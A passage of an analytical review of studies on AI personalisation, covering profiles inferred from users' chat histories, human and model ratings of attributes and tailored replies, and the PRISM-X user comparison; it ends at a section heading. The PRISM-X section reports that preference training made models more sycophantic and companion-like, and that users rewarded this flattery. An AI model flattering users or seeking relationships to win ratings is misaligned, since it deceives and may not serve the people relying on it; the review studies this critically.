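Few studies seem to have tested on real histories whether different models write different profiles of the same person. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) did so in *RealCompanion*, with ten people who had talked to an AI companion over periods of 36 to 120 days. The researchers released 27,218 messages with the participants' consent, after a model had reworded every message to hide identities. Two of the ten account for 73% of the messages.

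Three AI systems read each person's whole conversation history and filled in two files, and they did this three times. One file mainly holds facts, such as the names of relatives. The other is a persona, which describes how the person thinks and behaves. It includes a low, medium or high rating for each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), a list of quirks, and notes on up to 21 other dimensions of personality.

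Behnam and colleagues compared the files with an answer key. Precision is the share of a system's statements that match the key, and recall is the share of the key that the system recovered. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the matches, FP the statements with no match in the key and FN the items the system missed.

| System | Persona precision | Persona recall | Persona F1 | Facts F1 |
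|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.893 | 0.686 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, in Codex | 0.573 | 0.861 | 0.688 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Antigravity | 0.591 | 0.861 | 0.701 | 0.78 |

The persona scores are nearly identical, although Claude processed about 31 times as much text as GPT-5.6-sol. The systems' personas also overlapped far more with each other (0.86 to 0.88 on the same F1 measure) than with the key. For every 100 items the systems recovered from the key, they added 70 to 80 that were not in it. Behnam and colleagues take this as evidence that AI systems "see the person, and then imagine more".

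At least for the long histories, the extra statements are more likely due to flaws in the key than to over-reading. A chain of models built the key, and the researchers reviewed it by hand. A late step in the chain read only the first 14,000 characters of the evidence that earlier steps had collected. For the person with the longest history, the earlier steps had found support for 19 of the 21 personality dimensions, but the final key kept only two. A system that wrote about the other 17 lost points for each. Across the four longest histories, the chain had at some point found support for 83% to 94% of the dimensions that systems supposedly imagined. Behnam and colleagues report this in an appendix but still describe the extra statements as over-reading in their abstract.

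The agreement between systems also means less than it appears to, because for the 21 dimensions, two profiles match whenever both contain an entry. If Claude wrote that someone trusts people easily and Gemini wrote that the same person trusts nobody, they would count as agreeing. On the two longest histories, every system filled in 20 or 21 of the dimensions, which guarantees a high overlap.

The Big Five ratings do allow a comparison of content, and all three runs of a system matched the key on 62% to 70% of them. Every miss was off by a single level, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because the instructions told the systems to answer "medium" when evidence was thin, and "medium" can never be off by more than one level.

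The models differed somewhat on more specific items. Claude named 44% of the people, places and other entities in the key in all three of its runs, while the other two systems named between 23% and 31%. Gemini's files were the weakest on basic facts about identity. But the set-ups differed as well as the models. GPT-5.6-sol usually received a whole history in one request, whereas Gemini read the two longest in pieces. For one person, most of the Claude agents writing the persona answered from an automatic summary because the history had nearly filled their context.

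RealCompanion leaves out most of the interesting comparisons between models, such as whether one guesses at users' politics more readily than another, or how often each declines to guess. Tests on other kinds of histories suggest that models vary. In LikeBench, for example, Qwen3 listed more than twice as many correct facts about each simulated user as DeepSeek R1.

### How often the past matters

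In a random sample of messages from the same conversations, only 3.4% required anything from outside the current thread. For those that did, the furthest message they depended on was typically about 2,000 messages back. Such estimates from real users are rare, and most benchmarks with invented users contain only questions that depend on the user's past.

Behnam and colleagues also had a model reply to these messages given different context, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 by how well it matched a reference. The average was 1.43 with no context and 1.62 with the three preceding messages. With ten messages picked from the history by keyword search, it was again 1.43, so poorly chosen memories were no better than none. Where the reference reply depended on something from the past, replacing the three preceding messages with the relevant past messages raised the score by 0.46.

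When the ten selected messages appeared under the heading "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat", the share of replies that drew on the past rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, even in response to messages that didn't call for it. A profile in a system prompt carries a similar label, so it may have a similar effect.

Profiles could still help with messages outside the 3.4%. If Nora likes short answers, knowing this could improve a reply to a question that makes sense without any history. People may also talk to a companion differently from how they talk to a work assistant.

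### Separating the writer from the responder

RealCompanion scores the profiles but doesn't test the replies a model would write from them. If people prefer assistant A's tailored replies to assistant B's, A may write better profiles, or it may make better use of any profile. A may also do especially well with its own profiles, perhaps because it phrases them in a way it interprets reliably.

A grid can separate these causes. Each model writes a profile from the same histories, and each model then answers the same questions with every profile. The people whose histories they are compare each tailored reply with the same responder's generic reply. Using the generic reply as the baseline keeps a responder's general ability from being mistaken for skill with profiles. The score for writer i and responder j splits into four parts:

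score_ij = average + writer_i + responder_j + match_ij.

Here is an example with invented scores. Each is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the tailored reply, so 50 means the profile made no difference.

| Invented scores | Responder A | Responder B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile written by A | 62 | 54 | 58 |
| Profile written by B | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Average | 57 | 53 | 55 |

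A's profiles average 58 and B's average 52, so the writer effect is 6 points in A's favour. Responder A averages 57 and responder B 53, a responder effect of 4 points. The same-model advantage is the average of the two cells where writer and responder are the same, minus the average of the two mixed cells:

(62 + 52)/2 − (54 + 52)/2 = 57 − 53 = 4 points.

Comparing only the finished products would give 62 for A and 52 for B. The gap of 10 is the sum of the writer effect (6) and the responder effect (4). The same-model advantage cancels out because both products benefit from it equally. Detecting it requires testing the mixed cells, in which one model writes the profile and the other responds.

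Users can already take a profile from one assistant to another, as in those cells. Google's *Make the switch* offers a prompt for users to paste into their current assistant, which then writes a summary of their preferences for Gemini to use. Anthropic has a similar import for Claude. In the invented example, a user who moves from A to B would do slightly better to bring A's profile along (54) than to let B write a new one (52), though both scores are lower than the user had with A.

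The sample has to be fairly large. With 400 independent comparisons in each cell, each score and the same-model advantage have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so an advantage of 4 points could easily be chance. With 1,600 per cell, the standard error falls to 1.25. The models should also write each profile several times, since a single draft may be unusually good or bad.

Two models aren't enough to establish why it matters that the same model writes the profile and the reply. If model A writes long profiles and only model A replies well when given long profiles, a grid of writers and responders will show a same-model advantage even if A's own phrasing makes no difference. With five or six models, researchers could check whether the advantage appears for each model with its own profiles or only among models that handle length in the same way. The transfer tests for POPI gave one trained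 writer's profiles to several responders, which covers a single row of such a grid.

### Is there a stable person to describe?

Inferring a profile from past conversations assumes that a person has lasting traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. The researchers took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, with each person's posts coming from different communities, and estimated 26 psychological characteristics from each post. They report that about 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person (state) and only 26% was between people (trait).

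The estimate rests on a standard formula, the intraclass correlation:

ICC = Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)].

The ICC's denominator includes both state variation and measurement error, and the study can't separate them. If the measurements are poor, the ICC will be low even for people who never change.

The measurements are probably poor. GPT-4o answered personality questionnaires in place of each post's author, once from word counts and once from passages that a language model had picked out. For the same characteristic in the same post, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of 0.06. Harry and colleagues point out that the overall pattern across all 26 characteristics correlated at 0.71. But some questionnaires run from 1 to 5 and others up to 7, and some values are popular with nearly everyone, so the patterns of two unrelated posts might look alike too.

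The number of posts per person is a further problem. Imagine that the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1. The average of three scores would still differ from person to person, with a variance of 1/3. An analyst who mistook all of that for real differences between people would get

ICC = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25.

Harry and colleagues' combined figures all lie between 0.25 and 0.30, and they acknowledge that sampling error inflates their estimate of how much people differ. If they did not correct for this error, an average of 0.27 would correspond to a true trait share of about 3.5%. They consider this reassuring because it makes the influence of traits even weaker, but it could equally mean that the method barely measures people.

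The scores contain some signal, since posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism and posts about personal finance scored higher on achievement. But subtracting each community's average lowered the ICC only from 0.273 to 0.266, so differences between community averages account for little of the variation the researchers attribute to context.

They also claim that language models are "state-blind", answering an anxious user and a confident one in much the same way. But their prompt told the model to answer as a person with the given characteristics, which tests how well it plays a role rather than how it treats a user. In a separate test, they added a psychological description of the user to a question and had three reward models score the same reply. One gave higher scores and two gave lower scores for all six types of user. The reward models seem to have reacted mainly to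 the presence of a description, which is a risk for anyone who uses profiles in training or judging.

Older psychological research makes the case for state more convincingly. Harry and colleagues cite work by the psychologist William Fleeson, who found that stable differences typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how people behave from one occasion to the next. People still have a typical level around which they vary, and a long history can reveal it. If ρ is the share due to stable differences on one occasion, the share for an average over k occasions is

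kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.3, this gives 56% for three occasions and 90% for twenty. Twenty chats would establish Nora's typical behaviour quite well, but even a perfect description of it would account for only 30% of the variation in her next chat. Preferences about replies may be more or less stable than behaviour, and neither Fleeson's figures nor the Reddit posts show which.

One remedy is for the profile to record the situation along with the preference. An entry such as "Wanted a short answer while fixing a spreadsheet" can help the responder distinguish that situation from a question about winter evenings. Judging whether a recorded preference applies to a new request is still hard. Behnam and colleagues describe CUPID, a 2025 benchmark in which each preference applies in only one kind of situation. None of the tested models achieved a precision above 50% when identifying which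 earlier situation a new request depended on.

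## Human judgments of each step, from reading the history to writing the reply

A tailored reply may disappoint because of the profile, the choice of which attribute to use, or the writing. Zhang and colleagues divide personalisation into these three steps and had people judge each one separately. Three annotators from Prolific made 5,949 judgments on attributes, 11,919 on whether an attribute mattered for a new question, and 1,101 on finished replies. The attributes described real WildChat users and, in the first step, some invented users for comparison. The people who wrote the real chats did not take part.

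### Attributes that readers doubted

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read each history and listed attributes of the user, with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each. The model was told to list as many attributes as possible and encouraged to infer them from hints. A program then dropped attributes with scores below 0.4 and merged near-duplicates. That threshold is low, since the model was told to use scores of 0.3 to 0.59 for anything "weakly implied or uncertain". One real user's list included "trying to extract text from docx files", which is a task rather than a trait. Another list included a note that the user might not have heard the latest news about Tina Turner.

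The annotators read each attribute alongside the conversations and rated it "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense". They judged 1,983 attributes from 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users, ten from each of three synthetic benchmarks. The share of attributes they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for the real users. The extractor, its instructions and the annotators were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the conversations. A developer who tests an extractor only on invented conversations will underestimate its mistakes.

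Invented chats led to errors too. Of the 1,225 attributes that annotators flagged, 357 came from the 30 invented users, or about 12 each, compared with about 18 for each WildChat user. These counts are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim, in Language Interaction Lab's blog post about the study, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026), that the main kinds of error barely exist in synthetic data.

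Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the flagged attributes by type of error.

| Type of error | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt does not support the attribute |
| Task content mistaken for the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
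| No meaning on its own | 6.0% | The attribute only describes the immediate task |
| Other | 3.7% | |

The annotators had not given reasons, so these are GPT-5.4's guesses at why a careful reader would object. Overgeneralisation's share may have been enlarged by the sorting instructions, which labelled it one of two "especially important" categories. GPT-5.4 saw only an excerpt of each conversation, so some of the missing evidence may have been elsewhere in the history.

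### A second model as a check

Many of these errors are easy to fix once someone notices them, so Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers, which are models that read an attribute with its evidence and flag the attribute if the evidence is too weak.

A verifier's recall is the share of problematic attributes that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If only the French line in Nora's three-line profile is wrong, a verifier that flags all three lines has 100% recall but 33% precision. F1 again combines the two.

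The published scores imply that about 35% of the attributes in the test were problematic. The first row below is calculated from that figure and shows how a verifier would score if it flagged every attribute.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything (calculated) | 35% | 100% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 23% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 48% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 with detailed criteria | 46% | 97% | 0.63 |
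| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 58% | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with detailed criteria | 48% | 93% | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the annotators' verdicts | 59% | 93% | 0.73 |

Llama, which had written the attributes, caught fewer than a quarter of the bad ones. Given the same brief instructions as the annotators, even GPT-5.4 did no better than flagging every attribute would have. Detailed criteria from the analysis of errors, such as rejecting any attribute that generalises from an isolated request, helped GPT-5.4 and Claude find nearly all the problems. However, more than half of their flags were false alarms. RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, did best after training on human verdicts.

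False alarms matter less than missed errors here because the program sends a flagged attribute back to the extractor, which can revise it. An unflagged mistake goes straight into the profile. In a trial with 250 attributes, this step raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to above 90%.

That is a large gain from a simple addition, but an extractor can also raise its acceptance rate by deleting attributes or making them vaguer. "Has asked for help with French" would pass but might be of no use to a responder. Acceptance also shows only that an attribute is plausible given the conversation. A reader of Nora's chats would probably accept "is vegetarian", even if the dinners were for a guest.

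### Which attributes matter for a question

In the second step, annotators saw a new prompt and one attribute at a time, and decided whether the attribute should influence the reply. The 41 prompts came from LIMA, a collection of high-quality instructions, rather than from the WildChat users. Zhang and colleagues matched each prompt with four users for whom Llama had found at least two attributes that might be relevant. Even after this filtering, each annotator marked only about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while five models marked between 40% and 60%. As an example of what this can lead to, the lab's blog post describes an assistant recommending a computer-themed holiday to someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

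Plain percentages of agreement are misleading when most answers are "no", because two people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two judges each mark 20% of attributes at random, both will say yes to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and no to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so p_e is 0.68. If they actually agree on 82%, kappa is (0.82 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.44.

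The average kappa was 0.426 between two annotators, 0.597 between two models and 0.300 between an annotator and a model. Zhang and colleagues call the agreement between annotators substantial for such a subjective task. It is moderate on a widely used scale and weak on a stricter one described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, where weak means 0.40 to 0.59.

The kappa of 0.300 understates how well the models recognise relevance. If an annotator marks 20% of attributes and a model marks 50%, chance agreement is 50%. Even if the model's selection includes everything the annotator chose, they still disagree about 30% of the attributes, so agreement can't exceed 70% and kappa can't exceed 0.40. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many attributes to use, and less about which ones matter most.

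The wording of the task may have encouraged the models to answer yes, since the instructions were to do so if the attribute would change the reply "in ANY way", including its tone or its choice of examples. The annotators had the same instructions but seem to have asked whether a change would be worth making, which is closer to what a user needs. According to a caption in the paper, the annotation page also displayed the models' votes. If the annotators saw those votes during the main study, their answers may have shifted towards the models', and the real gap between annotators and models would be wider.

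Out of every 100 attributes in the test, the majority of annotators marked about 18 as relevant. Claude over-selected, choosing about 40, including 15 of those 18.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select nothing (calculated) | 82% | none selected | 0% | 0 |
| Select everything (calculated) | 18% | 18% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 27% | 98% | 0.43 |
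| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 33% | 82% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 37% | 84% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 53% | 27% | 94% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 87% | 61% | 67% | 0.64 |

A system that never used the profile would have agreed with the annotators more often than any of the untrained models did. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure, because such a system would have missed every attribute that mattered.

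Many memory systems select attributes by their similarity to the prompt. This method worked badly, with an F1 of 0.24 when matching words and 0.38 when comparing meanings. The attribute "is vegetarian" shares no words with "What should I cook for my friends on Friday?", but it may change the whole answer.

Rewording the instructions helped only marginally, so Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reinforcement learning. The model reasoned about each attribute five times, and training rewarded verdicts that matched the majority. In one example, the attribute is that the user is creative, and the user asks how a mode differs from a scale in music theory. The untrained model answered yes because the reply could mention how composers use modes. After training, it answered no because a basic definition is the same for everyone.

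The trained model selected about as many attributes as people did, but it missed a third of the ones they chose. Most of the improvement came from learning to reject attributes. The test set had only five prompts, so the result may not hold for other kinds of question.

### Ratings of the finished replies

In the third step, five models wrote replies using only the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. This gave the models an advantage over a deployed assistant, which has no people to select attributes for it. The annotators then compared each tailored reply with a generic one, in random order and without being told which was which. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer tailored).

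In 54.6% of cases the rating was 3 or lower, meaning the tailored reply was no better than the generic one. That share includes ties, so it does not mean that people preferred the generic reply more than half the time. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of tailoring. If nobody gave a 1 or a 5, these two figures mean that about 45% of ratings favoured the tailored reply, 28% favoured the generic one and 27% were ties. If some people did, the share favouring the generic reply could be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

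The annotators also rated each pair of replies once for each relevant attribute instead of giving one overall verdict, so 80 comparisons produced 367 ratings from each annotator. The 54.6% is 601 of the 1,101 individual ratings. If a tailored reply makes excellent use of one attribute and ignores three others, an annotator might give it a 5 for the first and a 3 for each of the rest. Three of the four ratings would then count as "no better", even if the annotator preferred the tailored reply overall.

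Replies by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged slightly above 3. Those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below 3, so adding attributes that people considered relevant made their replies worse on average. With only 80 comparisons spread over five models, small differences between models mean little. But over-selection can't explain the weak results, because the models didn't select the attributes.

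### Why LLM judges gave higher scores

The same five models also rated the replies. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between each model's ratings and the annotators' average ratings. This correlation compares the order of two sets of ratings, and is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relation.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
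| Annotators | 3.18 | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every model gave higher ratings than the annotators. Llama's ratings were by far the highest, but their order matched the annotators' most closely. Zhang and colleagues write that ratings from open-weight models correlate poorly with human ratings and that those from proprietary models correlate better, but Llama, an open-weight model, is an exception.

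Zhang and colleagues suspected that some judges reward "mechanical attribute invocation", such as a reply that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then gives the same advice as the generic one. They used GPT-5.4 to identify replies that explicitly mentioned an attribute, then compared each judge's ratings of replies with and without such mentions. Several open-weight models rated replies with mentions higher. The annotators rated the two groups almost equally, with a gap of 0.03 points, and GPT-5.4's gap was −0.07. Claude rated replies with mentions 0.39 points lower, penalizing them more than the annotators did.

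Models that often mentioned attributes in their own replies also tended to reward mentions when judging. The correlation was 0.90 across only five models. A correlation this high would occur by chance about 4% of the time, since 5 of the 120 possible orderings of five models match at least this closely. The pattern is plausible but needs testing on more models. If it holds, a developer who uses the same model to write and judge tailored replies will get ratings that favor the model's own habits.

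Explicit mentions can't account for all of the gap between model and human ratings, since Claude penalised them and still gave higher ratings than people did. A friendly tone may also raise a model's ratings. Spohn and colleagues' judge, which was misled by replies that only pretended to know the user, also gave merely warm replies 3.92 out of 10 for personalisation, compared with 1.90 for ordinary replies.

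The low correlations need a fair comparison, because people also disagreed with each other. The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 on average. Simple arithmetic gives the score that a fourth, equally typical annotator would get against the average of the first three:

0.325 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.325)/3] ≈ 0.44.

The best LLM judges were not far behind, at 0.31 to 0.38. Zhang and colleagues also trained three small reward models on the human ratings, and these reached about 0.3. No judge can predict the average rating very well if the raters want different things.

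Other studies report much closer agreement. In *Personalized RewardBench*, an LLM judge preferred the same reply as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4.1 and people, a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In both studies, the model and the people applied the same written criteria. The replies in each *Personalized RewardBench* pair were also easy to tell apart, since people gave the better ones an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. Zhang and colleagues asked the harder question of whether one reply was preferable to another for a particular user.

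People also miss some kinds of error. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) paired each correct reply with one that contained a deliberate error in its use of an invented user's history. When a reply neglected something it should have used, two human annotators recognised the error 94.4% of the time, and the best of four LLM judges did so 63.9% of the time. When a reply used something that didn't apply, people recognised only 56.3% of the errors and the same judge recognised 70%. However, that judge also wrongly flagged 26% of the correct replies, compared with 5.5% for people. Perhaps people mind unnecessary tailoring less than the test's designers expected, which would fit the annotators' indifference to explicit mentions.

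### Three annotators in place of the users

Zhang and colleagues chose their annotators partly because they agreed with each other. For the relevance task, they tried out seven people, removed two whose answers differed greatly from the rest, and invited three whose pairwise kappa was between 0.4 and 0.6. Removing outliers is sensible when a question has a right answer and an outlier is probably careless, but with personalisation an outlier may just want far more tailoring than other people do. The 20% relevance rate and the kappa of 0.426 therefore come from three people who already judged relevance similarly.

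The conversations were all in English, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to mostly reflect Western conversational habits. What seems attentive in one culture may seem intrusive in another. Language Interaction Lab also warns against treating the annotators' average as a "human standard", because averaging hides the individual differences that personalisation is meant to serve.

Using strangers as annotators matters more for some steps than for others. Anyone who reads Nora's chats can see that one sentence for a hotel is poor evidence that she is learning French, so the findings about extraction are fairly secure. Judging whether her diet matters for a question about winter evenings takes some imagination, but most readers would probably reach a similar answer. Only Nora can say whether she would enjoy the French film anyway, and the ratings of finished replies depend on such questions.

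## A blind comparison by the people the models were personalised for

Zhang and colleagues had strangers rate the replies tailored to each user, but Kirk and colleagues asked the users themselves. For *PRISM-X*, they recontacted in September 2025 the 1,500 people whose preferences they had collected for PRISM almost two years earlier. The 530 who returned, born in 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had information about the person judging them.

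### The four models

The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same model trained further on the recorded choices of everyone in PRISM. The personal model was trained similarly but also had a learned embedding for each participant. The prompted model had no extra training, but its system prompt described the participant.

Each participant got a randomly chosen version of the prompted model. The model was either the same 8B Llama or the much larger 70B one, and its prompt contained either a few demographic details or a fuller text. The fuller text combined those details, the participant's own 2023 statement about how an AI should behave, and a profile that GPT-4o had inferred from their old conversations. Participants whose model had the fuller text were therefore judging the inferred profile together with information they had supplied themselves.

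Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on something tied to their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote an opening prompt, saw a reply from each of the four models, and picked the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. They then talked to the models in adjacent panels for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. They also gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10, although no money changed hands. The models' labels and positions changed from round to round, and all the models had instructions to keep replies to around 50 words.

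### Training with a personal embedding

The personal model represents participant i by an embedding

e_i = V w_i,

where V holds ten components that all participants share and w_i holds ten weights that belong to this participant alone. The embedding enters the model as ten extra tokens ahead of the prompt. The score r is the same as in Balepur and colleagues' DPO training, with the embedding e in place of the profile z. The loss adds two terms of the usual form,

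L = −E[α ln σ(r(x, y_c, e_i) − r(x, y_r, e_i)) + (1 − α) ln σ(r(x, y_c, e_0) − r(x, y_r, e_0))].

The first term trains the model to favour the chosen reply when it has this participant's embedding. The second does the same with e_0, the generic embedding for new users. Kirk and colleagues weighted the terms equally (α = 0.5). The pooled model used plain DPO, with no embeddings.

The personal model stores all its information about an individual in those ten weights. Everything else it learned is shared across users, so comparing the personal model with the pooled model shows how much the individual weights add.

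### What people preferred

The table shows the main results. In the second column, chance is 25%. The third column gives the odds of placing first after the full conversation, relative to the generic model. The ratings are calculated from the paper's regression, averaged over the four kinds of topic.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Odds of ranking first | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price against generic |
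|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.70 | 64.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | 63.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 59.0 | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 55.4 | −$0.22 |

The models come in the same order on every measure, but the differences are moderate. In a statistical model of the full rankings, the personal model has a 59% chance of ranking above the generic one, the pooled model 58% and the prompted model 43%. The two trained models had about the same advantage on emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered, as on the other topics.

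Most of the benefit came from training on everybody's choices. The personal model beat the pooled one in only 51% of comparisons, indistinguishable from a tie. Its 1.5-point lead in the ratings was statistically significant but depended on how the analysis treated technical failures. About 7% of conversations contained an error, such as a missing reply, and the pooled model had more errors than the others. Kirk and colleagues corrected for this statistically. When they instead dropped every round with an error, the lead shrank to 0.7 points, and when they dropped every participant who had encountered an error, it shrank to 0.4. The lead in first replies was more robust to the same checks.

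One explanation is that PRISM participants want similar things. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight personalisation methods and found that their performance can differ by up to 36% when users strongly disagree, so a more divided population might have gained more from personal embeddings. Another explanation is that people with different tastes ask different questions. A pooled model can then partly suit each person by learning to suit the question, without any information about who is asking. The ten weights may also be too few, or each person may have had too few conversations to set them well.

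Participants also rated how likely it was that each model knew their preferences. The prompted model, which had a description of them, scored 3.9 points below the generic model, while the pooled model, which had no information about who was asking, scored 5.5 points above the generic model. In 79% of rounds, the first reply that felt most personalised was also the favourite, so the ratings may mainly reflect how much people liked the reply. A user's impression that an assistant knows them is therefore weak evidence that it has used a profile well.

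### Did the summaries hurt?

Kirk and colleagues write that adding user context to the prompt "actively hurt preference alignment in our case". That result is for the whole prompted arm, which pools two kinds of prompt and two sizes of model. The paper's appendix has enough detail to separate these. The percentages below for the prompted versions are approximate because they come from a regression rather than a direct count.

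| Model and prompt | Rating | Favourite first reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, no user information (generic) | 59.0 | 22% |
| 8B, with summary | 58.4 | 18% |
| 8B, demographics only | 57.4 | 21% |
| 70B, with summary | 52.3 | 15% |
| 70B, demographics only | 51.4 | 14% |

The fairest test of the summaries is to compare the first two rows, which use the same responder. Their ratings differ by only 0.6 points, well within the summary version's margin of error of nearly 3. For the first reply, people chose the summary version somewhat less often, but its margin of error, about 15% to 22%, just reaches the generic model's share. The summaries did not help on either measure, and the evidence that they hurt is weak. Kirk and colleagues report no direct test of this difference, and each prompted version had only about a quarter of the participants.

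With either prompt, the 70B model scored about 7 points below the generic 8B model, whereas the 8B versions averaged only about 1 point below it. The 70B model's scores therefore account for most of the prompted arm's poor rating. The experiment had no 70B model without user information, so it can't show whether the descriptions made the larger model worse or whether people would have disliked its short replies anyway.

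Among the prompted versions, model size made more difference than the kind of prompt. Summaries and demographic details differed by only 0.9 points, while the two model sizes differed by 6 points, as much as the personal model's advantage over the generic one. The paper's remark that the differences between the prompted versions were minimal therefore holds for the kind of prompt but not for model size.

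A footnote in the paper reports mean ratings of 52 for demographic prompts and 59 for summaries. This conflicts with the appendix, where the kind of prompt makes no significant difference. The footnote's figures are close to the averages for the two model sizes, about 52 for the 70B and 58 for the 8B, so the labels may have been mixed up. Even if the footnote is correct, the mean for summaries would only equal the generic model's.

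### How much was due to length

The prompted model's first replies averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. Participants liked longer replies. Each extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the reply. If length had the same effect everywhere, a reply 44 characters shorter than the generic one would have its odds multiplied by

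1.57^(−0.44) ≈ 0.82.

The actual figure for the prompted model was 0.80, so length alone could account for nearly all of its deficit in first choices. When Kirk and colleagues added length to their regressions, the prompted model did about as well as the generic one in first choices (odds of 0.98) and rankings (1.00), but its ratings were still 2 points lower.

The adjustment doesn't explain why the replies were shorter. The prompts may be partly responsible. The portrait of the retired man, for example, says he favours concise answers, and a responder that reads this may well shorten its reply. If so, the profile itself made replies shorter, and adjusting for length hides a real drawback of using it. But the larger model may also have followed the 50-word limit more strictly. Fifty words come to roughly 300 characters, so the trained models were exceeding the limit, and participants seem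 to have preferred the longer replies.

Adjusting for length also reduces the trained models' advantages. In first choices, the pooled model's lead over the generic model disappears (1.02), while the personal model keeps a small lead (1.14). Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign that individual tailoring does more than lengthen replies. The rankings don't support that reading, because the personal and pooled models have the same adjusted odds in them (1.19).

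### Other limits of the comparison

The summaries described people as they had been in 2023, and the share of participants who used a language model daily had since risen from 5% to 32%. But when participants saw their old statements about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Slightly under half made changes when invited to, and most of the changes were small. The personal embeddings came from the same old conversations, so outdated information can't explain why the personal model did better than the prompted one.

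The choice of responders is a more serious limit. Both were open-weight Llama models from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their prompting arm as uncompetitive with what leading companies could build. They expect prompting to work better in stronger models. A 50-word reply also leaves little room to use a profile. If Nora asks about winter evenings, 50 words are enough to suggest a vegetable curry and a French film, but a plan for a whole winter would give the responder many more chances to use or misuse her profile.

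The design also tests two changes at once, because the personal model represents the user differently from the prompted model and, unlike it, was trained on human choices. A pooled model with a written profile in its prompt would have separated the two. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this missing combination matters, since their small model benefited from profiles only after training with them.

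### Traits that raters rewarded

To find out what training had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' replies in each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and unearned flattery. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a companion, for instance by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete content that fitted the user's situation.

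The trained models scored higher on all three, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each. The last column is the product of the first two and roughly indicates how much each change may have contributed to the trained models' lead of about 6.9 points over the other two models.

| Trait | Increase with training | Rating points per unit | Rough contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
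| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

By this estimate, roughly a quarter of the lead is associated with flattery and friendliness, though some other quality of the replies could explain the association. The scores also depend on what GPT-5.4 classifies as sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues confirmed that it gave similar scores when it repeated the task, but this doesn't show that people would agree with those scores.

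Still, the mechanism is simple: people choose the more agreeable reply, training makes agreeable replies more likely, and people then prefer the trained model. An experiment that took 52 minutes on average can't show whether months of such replies are good for anyone. Higher ratings are therefore ambiguous evidence that a model is good for its users, even when those users give the ratings.

In GPT-5.4's scoring, the prompted model was lowest on all three traits, including specificity, which means its replies fitted the participant's situation least even though it was given information about them. Its shorter replies may partly explain this. Its low sycophancy is notable because other studies find that information about the user can make a model more sycophantic.

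### Which methods people accept

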